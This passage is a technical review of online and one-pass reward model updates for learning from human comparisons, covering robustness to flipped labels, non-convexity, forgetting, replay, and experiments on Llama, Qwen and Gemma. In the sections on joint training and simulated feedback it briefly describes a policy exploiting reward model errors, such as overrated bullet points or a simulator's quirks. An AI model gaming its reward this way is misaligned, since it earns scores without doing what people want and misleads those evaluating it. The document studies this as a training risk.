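When updates use the local norm, a flipped answer moves the weights more in directions the data have barely covered. In the earlier example with 990 comparisons of one feature and 10 of another, a flip moves the first weight by about 0.004 and the second by about 0.36. Flips also distort the estimate more where the logistic curve is flat. Turning 1% of all answers from wins into losses lowers the estimated gap by 0.04 if the two responses are equally good, but by 0.9 if the true gap is 5, which brings the estimate down to 4.1.

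### Giving less weight to uncertain comparisons

Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, limit the damage by reducing the weight of comparisons in poorly covered directions. In their setting, an adversary sees the pair and the person's true answer, and can flip up to C answers. The learner refits θ in every round and gives each comparison the weight

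w = min(1, α/√(zᵀΣ⁻¹z))

where Σ = λI + (1/κ) Σ_i w_i z_i z_iᵀ summarises the earlier comparisons and α is a positive number. With α = 0.5, a comparison with an uncertainty of 0.35 keeps its full weight, while one with an uncertainty of 0.99 gets about half. A flip changes the summed gradient by wz, and this weight ensures that the change, measured by √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z), is at most α. C flips therefore widen the confidence set by at most αC. The learner doesn't have to detect which answers are false, but it also discounts honest answers about unfamiliar pairs, which are the most informative ones.

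With α = √(κd)/C, the decision regret is at most of order

κd√T + κdC

up to logarithms, so each flip adds about κd. Di and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, but for a link whose slope is as small as 1/κ even between equally good responses. The logistic curve is steepest there. For that link and features of norm at most 1, a second version of their algorithm replaces κd√T with dB^1.5√T. The cost of flips is then κdBC, and there is a further term that doesn't grow with T apart from logarithms. In simulations, Di and colleagues' original method had lower regret under several kinds of attack than existing dueling-bandit methods.

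*A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (Kim, Lee and Yun, 2026) applies the same idea to the one-pass local-norm update. It multiplies the newest loss by a similar weight, based on the accumulated curvature, and otherwise leaves the update unchanged. The paper's learner picks single actions and observes rewards directly, but the error bound should transfer to comparisons if we replace the action's features with z, as it did for the undiscounted update.

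The proof adds up the effects of the flips round by round. If X is the largest error so far in the local norm and β the usual radius, the weights give

X² ≤ β² + 2ηαCX

and so X is at most β + 2ηαC. The one-pass form makes this easier, because each flip affects the error in the same round that set its weight. A refit would evaluate all the old flips at the latest parameter, whose curvature may be different.

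Kim and colleagues also prove that any method must have regret of at least order dC on some problem. They consider d versions of a problem, each with a different best action. The adversary hides the best action by lowering its reward, but needs to do this only when the learner picks that action. A learner that can't tell the versions apart picks it about one time in d, so a budget of C hides it for a number of rounds proportional to d. Their upper bound has an extra factor of κ. Their algorithm can actually incur this factor, because an action that succeeds only once in κ attempts appears always to fail if the adversary erases each success. A budget of C then lasts for about κC rounds. They leave open whether another algorithm could avoid the factor.

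The theoretical settings largely remove the protection for large models. With B = 1, 4,096 features and α = √d/C, Kim and colleagues' λ is at least 114,688. Every answer then keeps its full weight of 1 unless the developer allows for more than about 21,000 corrupted answers. With ten features, the threshold is about 53.

### How many wrong answers can the theory tolerate?

All these settings of α require knowing C. A developer who doesn't know C can choose a tolerance instead. If the actual number of flips stays below the tolerance, Di and colleagues' guarantee holds with the tolerance in place of C. Otherwise, the guarantee gives no useful bound. A tolerance of √T leaves the order of the regret unchanged. Di and colleagues cite a 2022 result that no method can have near-optimal regret when there is no corruption and also guarantee sublinear regret when corruption is much larger than √T.

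For T = 30,000, √T is only 173, or 0.6% of the answers. If that many answers are wrong, Di and colleagues' bound on the loss is about 33,000 out of a possible 120,000, assuming ten features and BL = 1 and ignoring constants and logarithms. If 5% of the answers are wrong, C is 1,500 and the bound exceeds the largest possible loss.

*Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in the worst case, the problem does not become easier when people's mistakes shrink as they learn what they like. In its model, people misjudge the reward gap in round t by at most order t^(a−1), for some a between 0 and 1. The regret is at least of order d√T or dT^a, whichever is larger, even if the learner knows a. A mirror-descent method that directly adjusts the shown option matches this bound up to logarithmic factors, using smaller steps when a is larger. If a is unknown,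 smaller steps still tolerate more error but increase regret when the answers are accurate. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (2026) adds late answers, which raise the lower bound further because an adversary can withhold all feedback for a stretch of rounds.

These methods suit rare, deliberate flips better than ordinary carelessness. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) allows only one label for each trial, so the learner can't detect a flip by asking again, but developers usually can. If three people each independently mislabel 5% of clear-cut pairs, at least two are wrong on only 0.7% of those pairs. The developer should still train on the separate answers, because majority votes distort the link between reward differences and choice probabilities.

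If the developer knows the error rate, they can also build it into the link. With 5% random errors, the probability that the first response wins becomes 0.05 + 0.9σ(z·θ). The loss on any answer is then at most 3.0, and after a wrong prediction at a gap of 5, the gradient is about nine times smaller than under the ordinary logistic loss. But this loss is not convex, so the regret guarantees for online gradient descent no longer apply.

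## Do the methods work for reward models built on language models?

In the two main experiments, reward models that learned from comparisons as they arrived did about as well as models trained on stored data, or much better. But neither experiment ran the algorithms that the earlier theorems cover, and most of the labels came from other AI models instead of people.

How much of the theory applies depends on which weights the update changes. The earlier guarantees assume that the language model's features stay fixed and only the d weights in θ change. A last-layer update meets this assumption, but a full update does not, because it also changes the billions of weights that produce the features.

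### What training the features changes

Let w contain every weight in the network, and let q be the gradient, with respect to w, of the first response's reward minus the second's. The gradient of the logistic loss is then (p − y) q, so online gradient descent looks the same as before, with q in place of z. But the Hessian has an additional term:

σ′ q qᵀ + (p − y) × (second derivatives of the first reward − those of the second)

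For linear rewards this term is zero. In a network it can have negative eigenvalues, which can make the loss non-convex. Suppose the reward gap is the product uv of two weights, and the first response wins. The loss is 0.31 at (1, 1) and at (−1, −1), but 0.69 halfway between them, at (0, 0). The gradient at (0, 0) is zero, so gradient descent that starts there never moves. The regret proofs fail at their first step, because the loss can lie below its tangent. Averaging the parameters over the stream can also fail, because the average of two good parameter settings can have a higher loss than either.

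The confidence set fails for a different reason. Its matrix C describes each past comparison by its feature difference z. When the features change, the same two responses have a different z, so C no longer describes what was measured in the past comparisons. A developer who kept the text can recompute C with the new network, but a one-pass update discards the text.

A full update can also damage what the model has already learned. Suppose a small network turns two raw inputs x into features Wx and computes the reward θ·Wx, with θ = (1, 1) and W having rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). Two pairs of responses have raw differences (1, 0) and (1, 1), so their feature differences are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. The model predicts a 73% win rate for the first response in each pair. Then the first response in the first pair loses, and the model takes a gradient step with η = 0.5.

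| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 73% | 73% |
| After a last-layer update | 65% | 73% |
| After a full update | 51% | 60% |

The last-layer update doesn't affect the second pair, but the full update does, because the raw inputs of the two pairs overlap and both pairs use the weights in W. With a smaller step that moved the first pair only to 65%, the second would still fall to 68%. If the 73% came from thousands of earlier comparisons, one answer about a different pair would have undone some of what the model learned from them, which machine-learning researchers call forgetting. The same overlap lets a network generalise, so a developer wouldn't want to remove all of it.

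### Where one-pass updates save computation

With frozen features, refitting takes very little computation compared with running the language model. In the earlier calculation, refitting after each of 30,000 comparisons took about 4.4 billion gradient evaluations. With 4,096 features, that is about 7 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations. A language model with eight billion parameters uses about as many to read 4,500 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly ten responses with their prompts. The developer has to run the language model on all 60,000 responses anyway to get the features.

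One-pass updates save little of the total computation in the setting that the theorems cover. They could save far more under full updates, which the theorems don't cover, because refitting then means running the whole language model on every stored comparison again and differentiating through it.

### Approximating the curvature step

The local-norm update moves θ by η times v, where v solves Wv = (y − p) z and W is the accumulated curvature, including that of the newest comparison. In their language-model experiments, Li and colleagues avoid storing W or its inverse by solving this equation with conjugate gradients, an iterative method that needs only the product of W with a vector at each step. One can compute the product of a Hessian and a vector without forming the Hessian, by taking the dot product of the gradient with the vector and differentiating the result. This takes roughly as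 much work as computing two gradients. Li and colleagues stop after at most three conjugate-gradient steps.

There is still the problem that W contains the curvature of all past comparisons, which the program has discarded. Li and colleagues replace it with the curvature of the newest loss alone plus a damping term λ_t times the identity, where

λ_t = 0.8 × min(1, f(t/T))

and f is an increasing function, such as a linear one. The damping is meant to imitate the way curvature builds up. They also leave out the projection.

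These changes alter the algorithm more than they might appear to. With frozen features and one comparison at a time, the gradient and the newest curvature both lie along z. Conjugate gradients then finds the exact solution in one step, and the update becomes

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + η (y_t − p_t) z_t / (λ_t + p_t(1 − p_t)‖z_t‖²)

This is online gradient descent with an adjusted step size. The step is smaller when the two responses differ a lot, which partly protects against overshooting, as the implicit update does. But the update keeps no record of which directions past comparisons have measured. In the earlier example with 990 comparisons of one feature and 10 of another, a new answer would move both weights by the same amount, whereas refitting would move them by 0.002 and 0.18. Processing several comparisons together lets the update distinguish the directions within that batch, but that information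 is lost when the next batch arrives.

The damping doesn't make up for this, because it is the same in every direction. It also grows little. For evenly matched responses with ‖z‖ = 1, the denominator rises from 0.25 to 1.05 over the whole stream, so the steps shrink by a factor of about four whether the stream has a thousand comparisons or a million. The schedule also requires knowing T in advance.

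Full updates add another difficulty because conjugate gradients is designed for positive curvature. In the example where the gap is uv, the Hessian at (0, 0) has eigenvalues of 0.5 and −0.5. If the damping is below 0.5, one eigenvalue stays negative, and a step near that point can increase the loss. With a linear f, the damping λ_t stays below 0.5 for the first 62% of the stream.

### Experiments with last-layer updates

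Li and colleagues tested this version on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Most of the comparisons came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with about 64,000 prompts and four responses to each. GPT-4 had rated the responses for qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. The experiments used a binarized version of the dataset, which pairs the highest-rated response to each prompt with a random one of the other three and records the highest-rated one as the winner.

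The labels therefore reflect GPT-4's judgement and lack the randomness that the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The response with the higher rating always wins, however small the difference. A second dataset, Mixture2, combines UltraFeedback with other collections, including Anthropic's human comparisons.

In the first experiment, the reward model received 30,000 randomly chosen comparisons. The one-pass method reached a lower loss and higher test accuracy than the baseline with both language models on UltraFeedback, and with Llama on Mixture2. The baseline also took small-batch steps, using stochastic gradient descent on the likelihood, so this result isn't evidence that a one-pass update predicts better than a fully converged refit. When Li and colleagues added Adam, a common optimiser that scales each weight's step by its recent gradients, the one-pass method stayed ahead by a smaller margin.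 They suggest that Adam already captures some of the curvature.

In the second experiment, each method could use only 6,400 comparisons from the UltraFeedback training data, in batches of eight, chosen either at random or by active selection. "Refit" in the table is the likelihood-based baseline.

| Method | Llama accuracy | Llama time (s) | Qwen accuracy | Qwen time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refit, random pairs | 69.51 ± 0.5% | 4,876 ± 47 | 67.36 ± 0.5% | 4,653 ± 121 |
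| Refit, active pairs | 69.82 ± 0.4% | 4,982 ± 52 | 67.25 ± 0.4% | 4,701 ± 103 |
| One-pass, random pairs | 68.97 ± 0.6% | 1,456 ± 31 | 66.80 ± 0.5% | 1,312 ± 47 |
| One-pass, active pairs | 70.43 ± 0.3% | 1,489 ± 36 | 67.11 ± 0.5% | 1,325 ± 54 |

The one-pass method had the best result on Llama, but it did slightly worse than refitting in the other three comparisons. On average, it was 0.16 percentage points less accurate, well within the error bars. The table therefore supports the claim that the two methods are equally accurate, but not that the one-pass method is better. Active selection improved the one-pass method by 1.5 points on Llama and 0.3 on Qwen, but made almost no difference to refitting.

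The one-pass method was 3.3 times as fast as the baseline for Llama and 3.5 times as fast for Qwen, but these ratios are hard to interpret. A baseline that went through all the stored comparisons once after every batch of eight would process about 2.6 million comparisons in total, 400 times as many as the one-pass method. Either work common to both methods takes up most of the time, or the baseline did much less work than that. If the program stored the frozen features, refitting the last layer should take seconds. I wouldn't expect the measured ratios to carry over to a different implementation.

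These figures are from the second version of the paper. The third and latest version, which Li and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference, lists the same two models and two datasets.

The active selection also differs from the theory. Instead of calculating the uncertainty of each reward gap, Li and colleagues rank the responses to a prompt by predicted reward and compare the highest with the lowest. This gives varied features, but it also picks pairs whose result the model already predicts with confidence. At a predicted gap of 4, the expected win rate is 98%, and a comparison provides about one-fourteenth of the curvature it would for evenly matched responses with the same ‖z‖. In *Active Reward Modeling*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) argue that a good dataset should cover the feature space with comparisons between responses that differ moderately in reward.

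### Learning while in use

The third experiment simulates a language model that keeps learning from its users. Li and colleagues split the prompts into 20 chunks. For each prompt, a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, generated 64 responses, and a selection rule chose two. An existing eight-billion-parameter reward model compared the two in place of users. After each chunk, the program updated both the new reward model and the language model.

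Their rule pairs the highest-scoring response with another from near the top of the ranking. With both the one-pass reward model and the baseline, it earned more total reward than choosing two responses at random, the best two, or the best and the worst. The two reward models gave similar results. The one-pass update again did about as well as the baseline when it changed all the weights of a one-billion-parameter reward model. That is the only test of the curvature step with updates to all the weights, and the rewards still came from another model.

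Direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model, did better than a baseline that chose pairs at random but worse than the methods that used Li and colleagues' selection rule. They conclude that a reward model may suit this kind of sequential learning better.

### From weekly retraining to an update every 64 choices

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues trained a reward model alongside the system it scored, using simulated robots and Atari games. People compared short clips of behaviour while training continued. Anthropic's 2022 loop for language models was slower, repeating about once a week. For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta also collected comparisons in weekly batches and trained successive reward models on the growing dataset.

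Research papers still treat a single round of reward model training as the norm. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the standard process and presents repeatedly collecting comparisons and updating the model as a more powerful alternative. AI companies publish little about how often they now update their reward models, so it is hard to tell how far they have moved away from a single round.

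The largest test of frequent updates is *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026. Its reward model and policy both start from Gemma, a Google language model with nine billion parameters. It compares four methods on up to 200,000 choices:

- Offline training collects all the choices with the initial policy, then trains the reward model and the policy once.
- Periodic training starts both models again from their initial weights after every 400 batches of 64 choices, using all the choices so far.
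- Online training updates both models after every batch of 64.
- Information-directed exploration adds an estimate of uncertainty to online training and uses it to choose the pairs.

A round of online training works as follows.

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. A simulated person compares two of the 16, chosen at random.
3. The reward model takes one gradient step on the 64 answers, changing all its weights.
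4. The policy takes a step on the same prompts, using the updated reward model.
5. The policy takes another step on 64 new prompts, for which only the reward model supplies scores.

Step 3 never revisits earlier batches, so it is in effect a one-pass update of a nine-billion-parameter network. It uses AdamW, an ordinary optimiser, with no curvature matrix.

With information-directed exploration, fewer than 20,000 choices gave the same performance as offline training with 200,000, measured by win rate against the initial policy on 1,000 new prompts. The announced thousandfold gain at a million choices is an extrapolation that extends the fitted curve for offline training from 200,000 choices to a billion, so the measured tenfold gain is more reliable.

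Even the tenfold gain calls for caution, because the human comparisons were simulated. The simulator is a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, which Google had trained on real human feedback. It converts its scores for the two responses into a Bradley-Terry probability and draws the answer at random with that probability. Its answers therefore follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly: its preferences never change, and it makes no careless mistakes beyond what the model allows. The same simulator is also used to calculate the final win rates, so a policy that learned to exploit its quirks would get a higher win rate for doing so.

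The gain also combines the effects of several changes. Online training collects comparisons of the newest policy's responses, which already gives it a large advantage over offline training, and the method also chooses its pairs and trains its policy differently. To isolate the effect of the one-pass reward update, a developer would need to compare it with a version that refits the reward model to the stored choices after every batch and keeps everything else the same. The paper compares win rates for a given number of labels, and it deliberately omits details needed to reproduce the results.

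### Uncertainty without a confidence set

A nine-billion-parameter network has no usable confidence set, so *Efficient Exploration at Scale* estimates uncertainty from how much the predictions of 100 small networks, added on top of the shared network, differ. Each small network has its own random starting weights and a random component that training never changes. All of them are trained on the same choices. Their predictions are similar for responses like those in the data and differ elsewhere. Together, the small networks add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

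For each prompt, the method picks the pair of responses whose predicted win rate varies most across the 100 networks, out of the 120 possible pairs among 16 responses. Large reward gaps fall on the flat parts of the logistic curve, where changing the gap barely changes the win rate. If half of the networks predict a gap of 3 for one pair and the other half predict 5, their win rates are 95% and 99%. If they predict −0.5 and 0.5 for a second pair, the win rates are 38% and 62%. The method picks the second pair, even though its predicted gap varies less. The theoretical rule based on √(zᵀC⁻¹z) measures only the uncertainty of the gap, so it would pick the first.

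In one example, the prompt is to classify a comment's sentiment as positive or negative. The method would select "positive" and "Neutral" for comparison and avoid pairing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment.", since these mean the same thing.

Training the 100 small networks doesn't change the shared features, so it can't cause the kind of damage in the earlier example. But the main reward model changes those features after every batch. The small networks then have to adapt to features that keep changing, and their disagreement isn't guaranteed to match the real error.

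### When the policy changes too

Joint training lets new comparisons correct errors that the policy has begun to exploit. Suppose a reward model overrates bullet points. The policy starts using them more, but responses without them win some comparisons, so the weight on bullet points falls. However, if the policy switches to bullet points completely before the weight is corrected, both responses in every comparison have them, so the feature cancels in z and the comparisons can no longer correct its weight. Sampling varied responses delays this, and so does drawing one response in each pair from a reference policy, as in the greedy method of Wu and colleagues.

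Training can also become unstable. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Stopping before the collapse or lowering the step size avoided it but gave worse results. The remedy was a small change to the policy's training signal. For a response Y compared with Y′, the update raises or lowers the probability of Y in proportion to

p − ½ + ε

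where p is the reward model's probability that Y beats Y′, and ε is a small positive number. With p = 0.6 and ε = 0.02, say, the better response gets 0.12 and the worse one −0.08, instead of 0.10 and −0.10. One plausible reason this helps is that lowering a response's probability doesn't determine which responses become more likely instead, and some of those may be bad. The paper shows that the change works in its experiments but doesn't prove why.

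This signal suits a reward model that keeps changing, because adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt doesn't affect the signal. Apart from ε, the signal also stays between −½ and ½, however large the rewards become. A reward model that ranks responses wrongly can still push the policy toward worse ones.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* also tested updating the policy directly from the choices, without a reward model. The best version did somewhat better than offline training but much worse than online training with a reward model. This agrees with what Li and colleagues found for direct preference optimisation.

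### Forgetting, replay and relabelling

These experiments provide little evidence about forgetting, because both the DeepMind prompts and the 30,000 comparisons in the first experiment by Li and colleagues came in random order. When programming and casual questions are mixed together, the model keeps training on both. Forgetting is more likely when a month of one is followed by a month of the other. A developer could measure it by setting aside some early comparisons and checking the model's loss on them after later updates.

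The usual remedy is replay, which mixes stored comparisons into each new update. In the earlier two-pair example, the full update lowered the second pair's predicted win rate from 73% to 60%. If the stored comparisons of that pair favoured the first response 73% of the time, replaying them would give an average surprise of 0.13 and push the prediction back up.

Replay requires keeping the data, which one-pass updates avoid, but it takes little extra computation. The next table shows how many comparisons a reward model processes while 200,000 choices arrive in batches of 64, if each training run goes through its data once.

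| Schedule | Comparisons processed |
|---|---|
| One step on each new batch | 200,000 |
| The same, plus one old comparison for each new one | 400,000 |
| Retraining on everything every 400 batches | 917,000 |
| Retraining on everything after every batch | 313 million |

Replaying one old comparison for each new one takes less than half the computation of the periodic retraining in the DeepMind experiment, and the model is never more than 64 choices out of date. Neither experiment tested whether a model updated this way predicts as well as a retrained one.

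Which comparisons to replay depends on what has changed. A random sample of the whole history preserves old knowledge best, but it also brings back outdated preferences. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues trained repeatedly on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels would have enough weight as the total grew. This sliding window has the same trade-off between noise and lag as those discussed earlier.

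A developer who can't keep the answers could keep the pairs and the model's earlier predictions for them. Using the old prediction p_old in place of the label gives a gradient of (p − p_old) q, which is zero at first and grows only if later updates change the prediction. This keeps predictions close to their old values, including the mistaken ones, and adds no information.

Another option is to discard the old data and penalise changes to important weights. Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017, sets a separate penalty for each weight based on how strongly that weight affected past predictions. For the logistic loss, this is close to keeping only the diagonal of the accumulated curvature matrix. With nine billion weights, the diagonal has nine billion entries, while the full matrix would have about 8 × 10¹⁹. But the diagonal leaves out interactions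 between weights, and a weight's importance can change as the rest of the network changes.

Relabelling means rescoring stored data whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE, a method for training simulated robots that Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel published in 2021, does this for all stored behaviour so that the policy doesn't learn from outdated scores. Online training in the DeepMind experiment doesn't need relabelling because the policy learns from fresh responses, which the newest reward model scores. A developer who reuses old responses to save computation would need to relabel them.

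Only people can relabel the comparisons themselves, because only they know whether they still prefer the response they chose a year ago. If a developer instead draws labels for old pairs from the reward model's own predicted probabilities, the labels differ from its predictions by zero on average, so they add noise and no information.
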